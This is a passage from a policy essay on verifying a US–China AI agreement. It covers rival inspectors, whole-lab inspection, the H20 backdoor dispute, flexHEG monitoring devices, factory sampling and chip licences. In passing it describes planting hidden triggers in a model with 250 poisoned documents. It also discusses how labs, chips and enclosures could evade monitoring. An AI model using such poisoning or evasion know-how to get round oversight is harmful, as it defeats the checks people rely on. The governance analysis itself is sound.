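Armed forces and intelligence agencies also run AI systems, sometimes on computers that belong to ordinary companies. An inspector who read a data centre's list of jobs could learn what a military client was working on and how much it was spending. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment so that they can admit inspectors later at less risk. That would help protect the secrets of a radar laboratory, for example, but not secret AI work.

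Finally, an inspector would see where the power and cooling enter the building, which would help anyone planning to sabotage the building. Militaries may not even want a rival to know where their chips are. The United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out, but both also had missile submarines that could survive an attack on those bases. A country that kept most of its AI chips in a few dozen large buildings would have no such reserve.

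### Who could do the inspecting

The United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each other's missile bases. A government is most likely to believe its own people, and their reports go straight to the officials who must decide whether to keep the agreement. The inspected state has the most to fear from this arrangement, because the inspectors may be spies. It can delay a visit or keep them out of certain rooms, though either would arouse suspicion. Both states would have the same formal rights, but the one with more secrets at the inspected sites would lose more.

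Nuclear negotiators found ways to limit what such visits revealed. Under New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the host could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Other nuclear inspections have relied on weighing an object or measuring its outside. AI inspectors could count chips in sealed cabinets without seeing any data. But they couldn't check a rule about training this way, because the evidence of a violation would be in the code and data. Nuclear inspectors also make physical measurements that experts can check against an objective standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable method can yet detect in advance the harm an AI system might do.

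An international body could send inspectors from many countries and tell governments only whether a state had complied. Its inspectors might see as much as a rival's would, but both sides would receive the same verdict. This works only if each side trusts the staff to keep its secrets and report the other's violations. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. West Germany accepted inspections anyway, and its officials saw that inspections could also reassure Moscow that there was no German bomb. Iraq had more reason to worry, because the CIA penetrated the United Nations teams that inspected it.

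*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give an international technical body the main job of verification and make leaks by its staff a crime. The United States and China would also run their own verification, using declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. This would reassure each government that the body was not covering for the other, but it would remove much of the privacy the body could have offered them.

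Companies could block inspections as well. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). AI companies have at least as much to protect, and American ones might worry as much about losing secrets to a domestic competitor as to a Chinese one.

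Few third countries have enough AI experts to supply inspectors, and most of those that do depend on American chips or Chinese trade, so their inspectors might not be neutral. Harack and colleagues suggest using a neutral country mainly for its location. The United States and China would build a data centre there together, and each would inspect and monitor all of it. A government could bring its code and models to the site for testing, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. The host might still seize the building, so each side could keep the right to wipe the machines immediately. Construction could start soon, but nobody has publicly shown how to secure such a site against the best state hackers.

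If automatic tests gave an unclear answer, a human assessor at the site could read the material and tell both governments only "compliant" or "not compliant". Because assessors would remember what they had read, Harack and colleagues suggest that they might have to stay out of government and AI companies for several years afterwards, or in extreme cases live at an isolated site. Governments might struggle to recruit good engineers on those terms.

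A jointly built device could give a yes-or-no answer without involving a person, much as the sensor outside the Soviet missile plant did. Each side would learn the same thing about the other and very little else. But a rival that could choose its own questions might learn a good deal, since twenty well-chosen ones can single out one possibility in a million. It could work out the size of a training run almost exactly by asking whether the run was larger than one size and then another. The two governments would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance. They would also need a procedure for investigating a "no", which could result from a secret training run or a faulty cable, and each would have to believe that the other had not rigged the device.

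If rival states rely on their intelligence services to check on each other, neither has to give the other access. Each side learns only what its own spies can find, and the two are unlikely to learn equal amounts. During the Cold War, American officials believed that their country's openness put it at a disadvantage against the more closed Soviet Union, and this made the United States keener on inspections. The United States may be in the same position with China today.

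Intelligence can also guide inspectors. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production after receiving intelligence about it. An AI inspectorate with the right to visit suspicious sites could also use tips, although a state might invent a suspicion to get inspectors into a building it wanted to see. An annual limit on such visits would discourage this abuse but also make real violations easier to hide.

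The rival's own inspectors seem the best choice for counting chips, because they provide the most reassurance and there is little for them to steal. A neutral site or a device that gives only a yes-or-no answer would be safer for checking code and data, but neither is ready. Until one is, perhaps for several years, a rule about training would have to rely on people.

### Opening whole laboratories

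Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, would fill the gap by accepting much more exposure. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. This takes Scher and Thiergart's idea of using physical access to make up for missing technology about as far as it can go.

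Much of the monitoring already exists. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and log experiments to track chip use. Inspectors could have AI agents search these records for suspicious work and then question the employees involved. To enforce a ban on automated AI research, they would start with the jobs that used the most compute and ask what each was for. They could also limit how long AI agents worked without supervision and stop agents from starting training runs.

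Inspectors who can read training data could also enforce finer rules. Much of a model's skill now comes from post-training, the training that developers do after the model has learned to predict text. An agreement could permit post-training that makes a model safer or better at medicine, while forbidding exercises meant to make it better at hacking. Inspectors could not tell these apart by counting chips, and they would learn little that way about research into better algorithms. If they could read a company's messages, they might notice such research early.

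The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for reading records. It requires states to give inspectors access to facility records, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. Choussat and Khoja prefer to compare their plan to American and Russian inspectors counting nuclear warheads by hand. But those inspectors counted objects at agreed sites, often with covers over them, and never read the bomb designers' notes. Nuclear inspections show that rivals can admit each other to very sensitive places, but not that they will let each other read everything.

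Choussat and Khoja are also confident that inspectors could catch violations without new inventions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that site inspections are possible today, but calls them labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites research that considers the most demanding audits, those meant to catch active deception, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A cheating company could keep a second set of logs or discuss the forbidden project on paper. This might be hard to sustain with thousands of employees, though a small team protected by the government would have a better chance.

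### Do the secrets leak anyway?

Choussat and Khoja accept that the inspectors they propose would see a company's trade secrets, but argue that rivals can already get these in other ways. Employees change jobs and publish research, and companies share breakthroughs on internal message boards that thousands of people can read. Spies can bribe or threaten staff, or break in through faults in networking software. They think that if a country tried to race ahead, its rival would soon learn its methods even without inspectors.

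American officials and researchers also describe a serious leak. Yusuf Mahmood told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies were about seven months behind and were benefiting from a state-backed campaign to steal American AI technology. Harack and colleagues observe that inspection would not weaken security if spies could already learn everything an inspector would see. But the seven-month gap suggests that spies do not learn everything, or do not learn it quickly, even if China's shortage of chips explains part of the gap.

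Stolen information may also be unreliable. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US commission on China that researchers have planted hidden triggers in a model using just 250 documents. Code that leaked from Anthropic included a routine to poison models built to copy its product. A Chinese laboratory therefore has to wonder whether a stolen American model or data set contains a trap. An inspector who could see which methods a company really used, and which had failed, would remove much of that doubt. Whole-lab inspection would give a rival better information than theft does, and probably sooner.

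Inspections could make cheating easier to detect, but they could also help the follower cheat faster by teaching it about the leader's existing work. This would shorten the response window. If inspection doubled the rate at which the follower learned from that work, the 12-month window in the simplified version of Gan's model would shrink to about 8.2 months, and deterring a breakout would take about 46% more monitoring.

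The country that is ahead in AI would give away the most through inspection. American companies would show Chinese inspectors methods that China does not yet have, while Chinese companies, several of which publish their models' weights, would have fewer unknown methods to reveal. An American government might reasonably conclude, as one did between the world wars, that it would lose more than it gained from inspection. Its main gain would be that inspectors could do much to settle whether China's leading companies are secretly working on AGI, the question that many Americans worry about most.

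China would also have secrets to protect. Inspectors counting chips in its data centres would find smuggled Nvidia hardware, and American investigators could use the serial numbers to trace the smugglers. The inspectors would also learn how well Huawei's chips work and how much Chinese companies still depend on American ones. Like Britain in the 1930s, China might not want its rival to know about such weaknesses. It would probably want Washington to promise not to use the inspectors' findings to enforce export controls, and Washington would find that promise hard to make.

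The two sides could reduce the damage from leaked secrets by delaying access. If inspectors saw work logs only after three months, a rival would learn of new ideas at least three months late. But the delay would use up a quarter of a 12-month response window, leaving inspectors nine months to find a breakout. A pause on new capability research would help more, because the companies would have fewer new secrets to reveal, though inspectors would still learn all the methods that existed when the pause began.

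Inspections could also make sabotage easier, a worry that Choussat and Khoja's own argument makes harder to dismiss. They write that if a country refused inspections, its rival could still slow its AI work by poisoning training data or attacking its chips with malicious software. Inspectors who had spent a year inside a company would know exactly where such an attack would do the most harm, and their government could use that knowledge if the agreement collapsed.

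### Projects outside the laboratory

Whole-lab inspection covers only known companies. A government could cheat by moving its best engineers to a military site while the companies passed every inspection. Choussat and Khoja propose tracking compute through chip makers' records, satellite images and electricity data. This might catch a very large project, but a smaller one could use the 69,000 chips in China that Plan A's count might miss. Inspectors in Shenzhen's offices would see none of its messages. Testing a country's released models for unexplained improvements wouldn't be enough to catch a secret project either, since it need not release anything.

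A government might also declare a military project but refuse to open it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran left a similar gap. Inspectors had extensive access to reactors and enrichment plants, but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap on the grounds that access to the bases could have given the United States targets for an attack, so Iran might have rejected a deal that required it. The gap was tolerable partly because a bomb also needs enriched uranium, and inspectors were watching the plants that made it. With AI, inspectors could leave a military laboratory closed only if they knew it had too few chips for a dangerous project.

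Early IAEA inspections concentrated on declared sites, so they repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to Baker, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite being inspected. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, and Baker found no known major failure of the stronger version. He recommends that states start with a limited system for AI too, and expand it when they have the political will. But the IAEA had decades to learn from its failures. If a response window lasts only months, the first secret AI project that inspectors miss could decide the race before anyone can improve the inspections.

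## Chips and monitoring devices that a rival may have built

A device attached to an AI chip could check what the chip was doing without inspectors having to read a company's code. But a state won't rely on the device if it suspects that the maker left a hidden weakness inside. Nvidia faced similar suspicion in China in 2025 over an ordinary commercial chip.

### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

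Nvidia designed the H20, a slowed-down AI chip, to satisfy American export rules. The Trump administration effectively banned its sale to China in 2025, then reversed the decision. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's security risks and submit proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and to American experts who had said the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. In Xinhua's account, the regulator cited no known flaw in the H20. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been telling companies to avoid the chip, most firmly for government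 or national security work.

Nvidia's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that the company's chips have no backdoors (hidden ways in) or kill switches (means of disabling them remotely) and never should. It argues that such features would give hackers a single point to attack, and cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found basic flaws in that device. But Nvidia's denial cannot settle the matter, because outsiders cannot inspect the full design of a chip such as the H20, and a government that had demanded a backdoor would presumably also have demanded secrecy.

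Beijing may have had other motives, such as steering buyers towards Huawei. In January 2026 it let three large technology companies buy the more powerful H200, according to Reuters reporting cited in the Washington Examiner. But if the fear is at least partly real, it makes sense to be stricter about government work, because an online shop can survive the sudden loss of some chips more easily than an army can. A treaty device would sit on the chips that matter most to the state, where Beijing has been least willing to take the risk.

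The tracking proposal that worried the regulator was probably the Chip Security Act, an American bill against smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The original bill also told the Commerce Department to study whether chips needed further mechanisms, including ones that could slow or disable them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Supporters answer that a software update would be enough to let a chip prove its location to within about 50 miles, and that this software could not read or stop the chip's work.

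The bill now says that nobody may read the Act as requiring a feature that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The quoted words mean only that the Act does not require kill switches, though the Fund concludes that the Act forbids them. A manufacturer could still add a kill switch, and a later Congress could order manufacturers to do so.

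The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, in a version that let companies choose how to prevent smuggling, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

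Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can confirm the identity and location of chips for American government inspections. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. This doesn't contradict Nvidia's 2025 denial, since the software isn't secret, but it would hardly reassure a Chinese official who wonders whose orders the company follows.

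### Who depends on whose hardware

Only about a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted for China in April 2026 came from Chinese chip designers. Nearly all the rest was American hardware that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled or rented abroad. The American share will probably fall. Eastland reported that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there, though the company sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October. The defence bill would also block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

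China also needs foreign machines to make its own chips. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, and the defence bill would require the company to get American permission to service restricted machines there. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have adapted to the shortage by using more efficient methods. If so, losing American chips could hurt China's AI industry less than these figures suggest.

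The United States buys hardly any Chinese AI chips, so for now China faces most of the danger of sabotage through hardware. The United States does rely on China for materials, since China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of its gallium. China could withhold these, but it can't hide a switch in a shipment of gallium. An agreement that put Chinese devices in American data centres would expose the United States to hardware sabotage as well.

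### Spying, sabotage and false certificates

If an American company built the monitoring devices for Chinese data centres, China would worry that the devices might copy its secrets or shut down its chips. If a Chinese company built them, the United States would worry that they might certify forbidden work as permitted. So neither country can supply the devices alone.

A hidden kill switch would also remove the threat that makes an agreement hold, which in Gan's main example is the rival's ability to restart its own programme. A country that cheated and could turn off its rival's chips first would get a payoff of 3.2 however quickly inspectors caught it, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement, and its rival would get 0.6. After paying for the least monitoring that deters cheating, a country with these payoffs would refuse to join if it thought the chance that the devices hid such a switch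 was more than about one in three, or much lower than that if it regarded defeat as a catastrophe.

### Inside a flexHEG

The flexHEG is an attempt to build a device that both sides could trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts. A small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and reads the data and instructions that pass in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor and detects attempts to open it.

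Suppose a developer has to show that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The guarantee processor on each chip counts that chip's operations and signs the count with a secret key. The processors exchange their counts over encrypted connections and add them up. They issue a signed certificate that the total was below the limit, without revealing the total, the code or the data.

The guarantee processor also needs a way to check whether the AI chip is reporting its work accurately. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour a design in which all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a store that the processor can read. The processor could then repeat a sample of the calculations. Nvidia's Blackwell chips contain 192 similar computing units, so a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power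 could check the work of one unit.

If someone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys, and the device can no longer sign certificates. The enclosure could also disable the AI chip permanently. A simpler enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would be enough for a verification-only agreement, as long as inspectors examined it. An agreement whose rules the chips enforce would need the kind that wipes the keys or disables the chip, because a state that had decided to break the agreement openly wouldn't care whether inspectors saw the damage.

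Such enclosures exist for small security processors. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the American standard for this equipment. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone did break an older IBM model, and it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a government. AI chips give off far more heat than these small processors, and an enclosure has to let that heat out. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention does much less than the full design and relies on detailed measurements of power use.

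### Four ways to build trust in the design

The quickest approach is for experts from both countries to examine an existing security processor. Some, such as OpenTitan, have published designs. A commercial maker would have to hand over its documents and source code, and reviewers could take chips apart to see whether they match the design. This would expose crude backdoors and many honest mistakes. But Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial designers rush products to market and seldom plan for attacks by governments, and that a subtle weakness can look like a normal design choice.

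Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The suspicion about DES was partly mistaken, which shows that even a harmless choice can cause years of distrust if nobody explains it. Researchers had worried since the 1970s about the agency's unexplained influence on the cipher's internal tables, but those tables turned out to protect it against an attack that academics published only around 1990.

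Designing a new device together would make such choices easier to explain. Each side could ask the other to justify every decision and reject any that served no clear purpose, so a planted weakness would be much harder to disguise. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may need joint design most, because engineers can often prove mathematically that a processor's logic is correct but have no comparable proof for physical defences. One side could still notice an honest mistake and keep quiet about it. Its intelligence agency could then exploit the flaw later, and nobody could show that its experts had known. The work would also be slow, and each side might learn how the other protects its own equipment.

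If the two sides can't work together that closely, they could fit every AI chip with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, built to the same specification. Nothing would leave the device unless both produced the same output. A hidden weakness in the Chinese processor would not be enough to certify a forbidden training run, because the American processor's output would differ. If the American processor hid secrets in its output, the mismatch with the Chinese one would keep that output from being released. Other countries could trust the pair as long as the two blocs didn't collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the second processor might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

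If the chip stops when the processors disagree, either bloc can sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers, a risk that Petrie and Aarne acknowledge. If the chip keeps running despite the disagreement, a state can ignore its rival's processor. Petrie and Aarne also describe three processors that decide by majority vote, which would overrule a single faulty or hostile one, but whoever built the third would settle every dispute between the other two.

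A verification-only agreement largely avoids this problem because a disagreement between the paired processors need not stop any work. The device would fail to produce a certificate, and inspectors would come to find out why. A hostile processor could still cause false alarms, but it couldn't shut down a data centre. Paired processors therefore seem much better suited to reporting on chips than to restricting them. The part that compares their outputs would also need to be protected from the chip's owner, perhaps by two nested enclosures, one from each bloc.

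Finally, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. American and Chinese engineers would each have good reason to make enclosures that the other side couldn't open unnoticed. This removes the danger that a state leaves itself a way into its own chips. But each state's most valuable hardware would then be sealed inside an enclosure built by a rival, which might contain a hidden sensor or a means of destroying the chip.

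In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the part that responds to tampering is self-contained, so nobody can trigger it remotely. The owner would have to open a sample of the enclosures to check that the rival had followed this design. Aarne and Petrie would also keep the enclosure's makers away from the finished chips, to give them less chance to exploit a weakness. An enclosure that only showed signs of tampering would be safer for the owner, because it would not need a way to destroy the chip. Aarne and Petrie advise against exchanging guarantee processors in this way, because a flaw in one could let its maker restrict the other bloc's chips.

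### Checking what the factory makes

Even if a chip's design is trusted, the factory could secretly build something else. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, the main member states, or both should oversee production. Each bloc would keep at least one person on site, and cameras would run continuously. Some machines might be unable to make any other design without the overseers' permission. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and the overseers would choose at random which laboratory received which chips, so that a cheat couldn't send altered chips to a laboratory it had bribed.

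Testers would also pick perhaps one finished device in 1,000 for a much closer examination, which could include imaging its circuits in detail. If 1,000 devices are compromised, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure but mislabel the formula as the chance that the testers pick none. The result depends heavily on how many devices the cheat needs:

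| Compromised devices | Chance of catching one, testing 1 in 1,000 | Chance of catching one, testing 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | more than 99.9% |

These figures assume that testers recognise every altered device they examine. If they recognise only half, the 63% falls to 39%. But a state that wanted to train a frontier model in secret would need far more than 1,000 devices. The earlier example involved 69,000 missing Chinese chips. If a state altered that many devices and testers examined one in 1,000, they would have a 97% chance of exposing the scheme, even if they recognised only one in twenty of the altered devices they examined.

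Testing a sample of devices offers little protection against theft. A single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model's weights, and testers would almost certainly miss it. Even if ten devices were altered, testers would have to examine about a quarter of everything the factory made to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Assigning devices to customers at random would help a little. If a factory made a million devices, 1,000 of them altered, a customer who bought 100,000 would receive about 100 of the altered ones, so a cheat couldn't easily collect them all in one data centre. Inspectors would still have to visit after installation, because an owner could tamper with an unaltered device then. Sampling only finds devices that differ from the approved design, so every sample would pass if the design itself had a hidden flaw.

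### Chips already in use

None of the millions of AI chips now in data centres came with a complete flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the device into all leading chip designs. Newer chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old ones useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work in earnest. If they started now, the transition would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped the devices would be ready for large-scale use by 2027.

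These dates depend on the world continuing to buy chips rapidly. At the recent growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year, today's chips would make up less than 3% of the total in three years. Under a cap on compute, they would remain a large share unless their owners scrapped them. A cap would keep the response window from shrinking in Gan's model, but it would also prolong the period in which untrusted chips matter. Negotiators who wanted both a cap and built-in devices would have to require owners to exchange old chips for new ones.

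Adding devices to existing chips would be faster. Engineers could plug a guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server, or replace the network controller, the part that connects chips to the wider data centre. Amazon already puts its own network controllers in servers built around Nvidia's chips, which suggests that the replacement doesn't have to come from the chip's designer. The option of adding devices matters for China, which can't buy the newest American chips and has many older ones. But an owner can separate an added device from its chip more easily than a built-in one, so the added device would need a good enclosure, or at least seals and cameras like those that nuclear inspectors use.

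Software would be faster still. Recent chips can already sign a record of the programs they load, which an auditor could check against the declared work. Such a record can't stop the owner from running other software, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that it would withstand a sophisticated state with free access to the hardware. The record also depends on secret keys that the manufacturer put in the chip, so China would have to trust Nvidia's keys and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

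Aarne and Petrie propose that states first take a census of existing chips, then recall some of them to add monitoring devices, and inspect the rest.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that early versions of the devices could grow out of American export controls. The United States would require them in data centres abroad that use restricted chips or models, and engineers would fix the faults they found. If governments later wanted an international agreement, they would open the designs to foreign experts and start work on a better version. This would provide years of practical experience, but the Chinese government would first know the device as a tool for keeping chips out of China. After the H20 dispute, it might well insist on starting again with a new design.

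## Whether a state can commit to blocking its own hardware

Suppose both governments trust the monitoring devices and have agreed to shut down their largest AI clusters whenever inspectors raise a serious alarm. The devices could show whether a cluster had stopped, but the government would still have to stop it. A government that was glad to sign might have good reason to refuse when the alarm came.

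### Why a promise to stop may not hold

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), imagines two gunslingers in a place with no effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Both would benefit from a promise to leave each other alone, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings kept the bakers honest, but they don't help here because a dead man can't retaliate. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The two sides could make a deal that both prefer to a fight, but at least one would later gain by breaking it, and nobody can make that side comply. The problem can arise even if they understand each other's motives perfectly.

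Fearon works out when the advantage of striking first rules out every deal. Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1, and striking first raises either side's chance of winning it from 30% to 70%. If a fight would do 0.1 of damage to each side, a state can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a surprise attack, so it would need at least that share to stay peaceful. The two states can't both have 0.6, so no deal will hold. If a fight would do 0.25 of damage to each side, a share of 0.45 is enough, and any division between 45:55 and 55:45 will hold.

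In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces several problems of this kind to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose two states divide a prize of 1 every year, and each year counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. One state's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 50% to 80%. If the other state fights now, at a cost of 1, it can expect 5 − 1 = 4. Both states would prefer a permanent equal split, worth 5 to each, to war. But from the second year the stronger state could demand nine-tenths of the prize each year, because its rival could then expect no more than the equivalent of a tenth a year from fighting. Even if the declining state got the whole prize in the first year, waiting would be worth only 1.9 to it, so it fights.

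Rapid progress in AI could shift power in this way, and an alarm would probably come just when a government feared such a shift. In Gan's main example, a state that stopped while its rival carried on would get 0.6, compared with 1.0 if it carried on too.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar promise, an American pledge not to use very powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. A penalty that looks large today could be trivial compared with what the country might later gain by breaking its word, and the leaders who made the pledge could change their minds or leave office. Making the promise public offers limited protection, since American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary. Spending money now to prove good intentions doesn't help either, because a government that planned to cheat would gladly spend it too.

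Patell and Guest see more promise in having a country place assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke its commitment. The country could also try to make the forbidden action impossible, as blocking chips is meant to do. A rival that expects to catch up may need the reassurance only until it does.

### When the owner switches off

The simplest arrangement is for the owner to turn off the chips while inspectors watch. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis see no technological obstacle to controls at the data-centre level, such as kill switches and limits on connections. They give their lowest readiness rating to restrictions built into the chips.

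Under a physical switch-off, neither state can stop the other's chips. If one refuses to switch off, inspectors can report the refusal, and the rival can restart its own programme. In a crisis or a war, the owner can expel the inspectors and turn the power back on, perhaps within hours. The parties could slow a restart by removing network cables and power supplies and storing them under seal, but the equipment would still be in the owner's country. A physical switch-off gives the rival some warning but does little to bind the owner. It also gives neither side a way to attack the other's chips, so governments would probably find it the easiest arrangement to sign.

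A government that promised a shutdown would also need the power to order one, and private companies own most American AI chips. The United States appears to have no law written for this purpose. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report large training runs, but not to stop them, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (Castro, 2024) mentions a Californian bill that would have required data centres to be able to shut down customers training dangerous models. The governor vetoed it later that year.

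A president would probably have to rely on older laws. The Defense Production Act lets the government put defence orders first and allocate materials and facilities, so a president could more easily use it to move chips to military work than to leave them idle. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act deals with threats from abroad and mainly covers property in which foreigners have an interest, so it would better support an order against a Chinese company renting American chips than one against Microsoft.

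A company told to leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle would surely sue, and a judge could suspend the order while the case went on. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A similar delay would use up about a quarter of the shortest workable response window in Gan's main example. Congress could avoid such a delay by passing a law before the agreement took effect. With the Chemical Weapons Convention, however, it didn't pass the law admitting international inspectors to private plants until 1998, about eighteen months after the treaty took effect. A law on AI chips would have to settle who could order a shutdown, for how long, and what the government owed the owners.

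China's government has broader powers and faces fewer obstacles. Under its Cybersecurity Law, regulators can suspend a company's business or revoke its permits, and the State Council can approve temporary limits on network communications in a region during a major security incident. A company would be unlikely to overturn such an order in court.

In 2021 China banned bitcoin mining, an industry that ran on halls full of specialised chips, and provincial officials had power companies cut miners off. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from nearly half in April to zero in July, then returned to about a fifth in September as miners resumed in secret. The ban shows that Beijing can stop most of a private computing industry within months, but that some of it may start again. A frontier training cluster would be much harder to hide than scattered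 mining machines.

A government that can issue an order this easily can also cancel it easily. If Congress had written the shutdown into law, a president who wanted to end it would normally have to persuade Congress to change the law, and China would see the debate. Chinese leaders could lift their own order overnight. Americans might therefore worry more about how long Beijing would keep its companies stopped than about whether it could stop them.

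### Licences from a state's own government

An operating licence would let a government stop chips without sending anyone to the building. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and could block a signal telling it to stop. The licence therefore has to expire, so that the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission, much as a train brakes when the driver lets go of the handle.

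Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design for a chip that needs new licences to keep running. The chip generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance, which shrinks with every operation, and the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice, and the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Petrie would build thousands of these circuits into every chip, so that anyone trying to unlock it would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts they control.

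Other versions are milder or quicker to introduce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one that slows a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. Scher and Thiergart think engineers may be able to use a software update to add licences to current chips, limiting either operations or time. Petrie warns that such a version could be vulnerable to physical attacks because it relies on a single security system in each chip.

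The length of the licence matters because a chip keeps working until its last licence expires. If a data centre with 100,000 chips renewed a 30-day licence just before the issuer began refusing renewals, it could still complete about 87% of the training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations described in the first section. With a three-day licence, it could complete less than 9%. But if licences are very short, a broken cable could stop a country's chips. Petrie suggests making them valid for some days, so that operators have time to restore communications or bring in licences on a storage device.

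If each government licensed only its own chips, it could stop a disobedient company or make stolen chips useless. It would also gain a great deal of power over its own citizens. But it could not stop a rival government from breaking the agreement, because the rival would go on signing licences for itself, and in a war it would sign as many as it liked.

Licences from a state's own government could still help with what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". Suppose China reports that 10,000 chips have disappeared. They may have gone down with a ship or be running in a secret data centre. Inspectors can't tell which, and if a few chips really do disappear every year, the excuse is always plausible. But if the chips need licences and China can prove that it has issued none for them, they can't be used, wherever they are.

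A government that says it has lost some of its chips can offer to block them. An honest government would give up nothing, since it no longer has the chips, but a dishonest one would lose its secret cluster. Because the offer is harder for a dishonest government to make, a rival can learn something from it that it couldn't learn from a speech or an expensive gesture, which either government could make just as easily.

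A government can show a licence it has issued, but it is much harder to prove that it never issued one. Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to stop states from secretly signing conflicting updates, which might help here too. Each state would keep its signing key inside a tamper-resistant processor that numbered everything it signed, so that inspectors could check for gaps. None of this would work for chips made without a licensing system, which include all those that smugglers have already brought into China.

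### Licences that need several signatures

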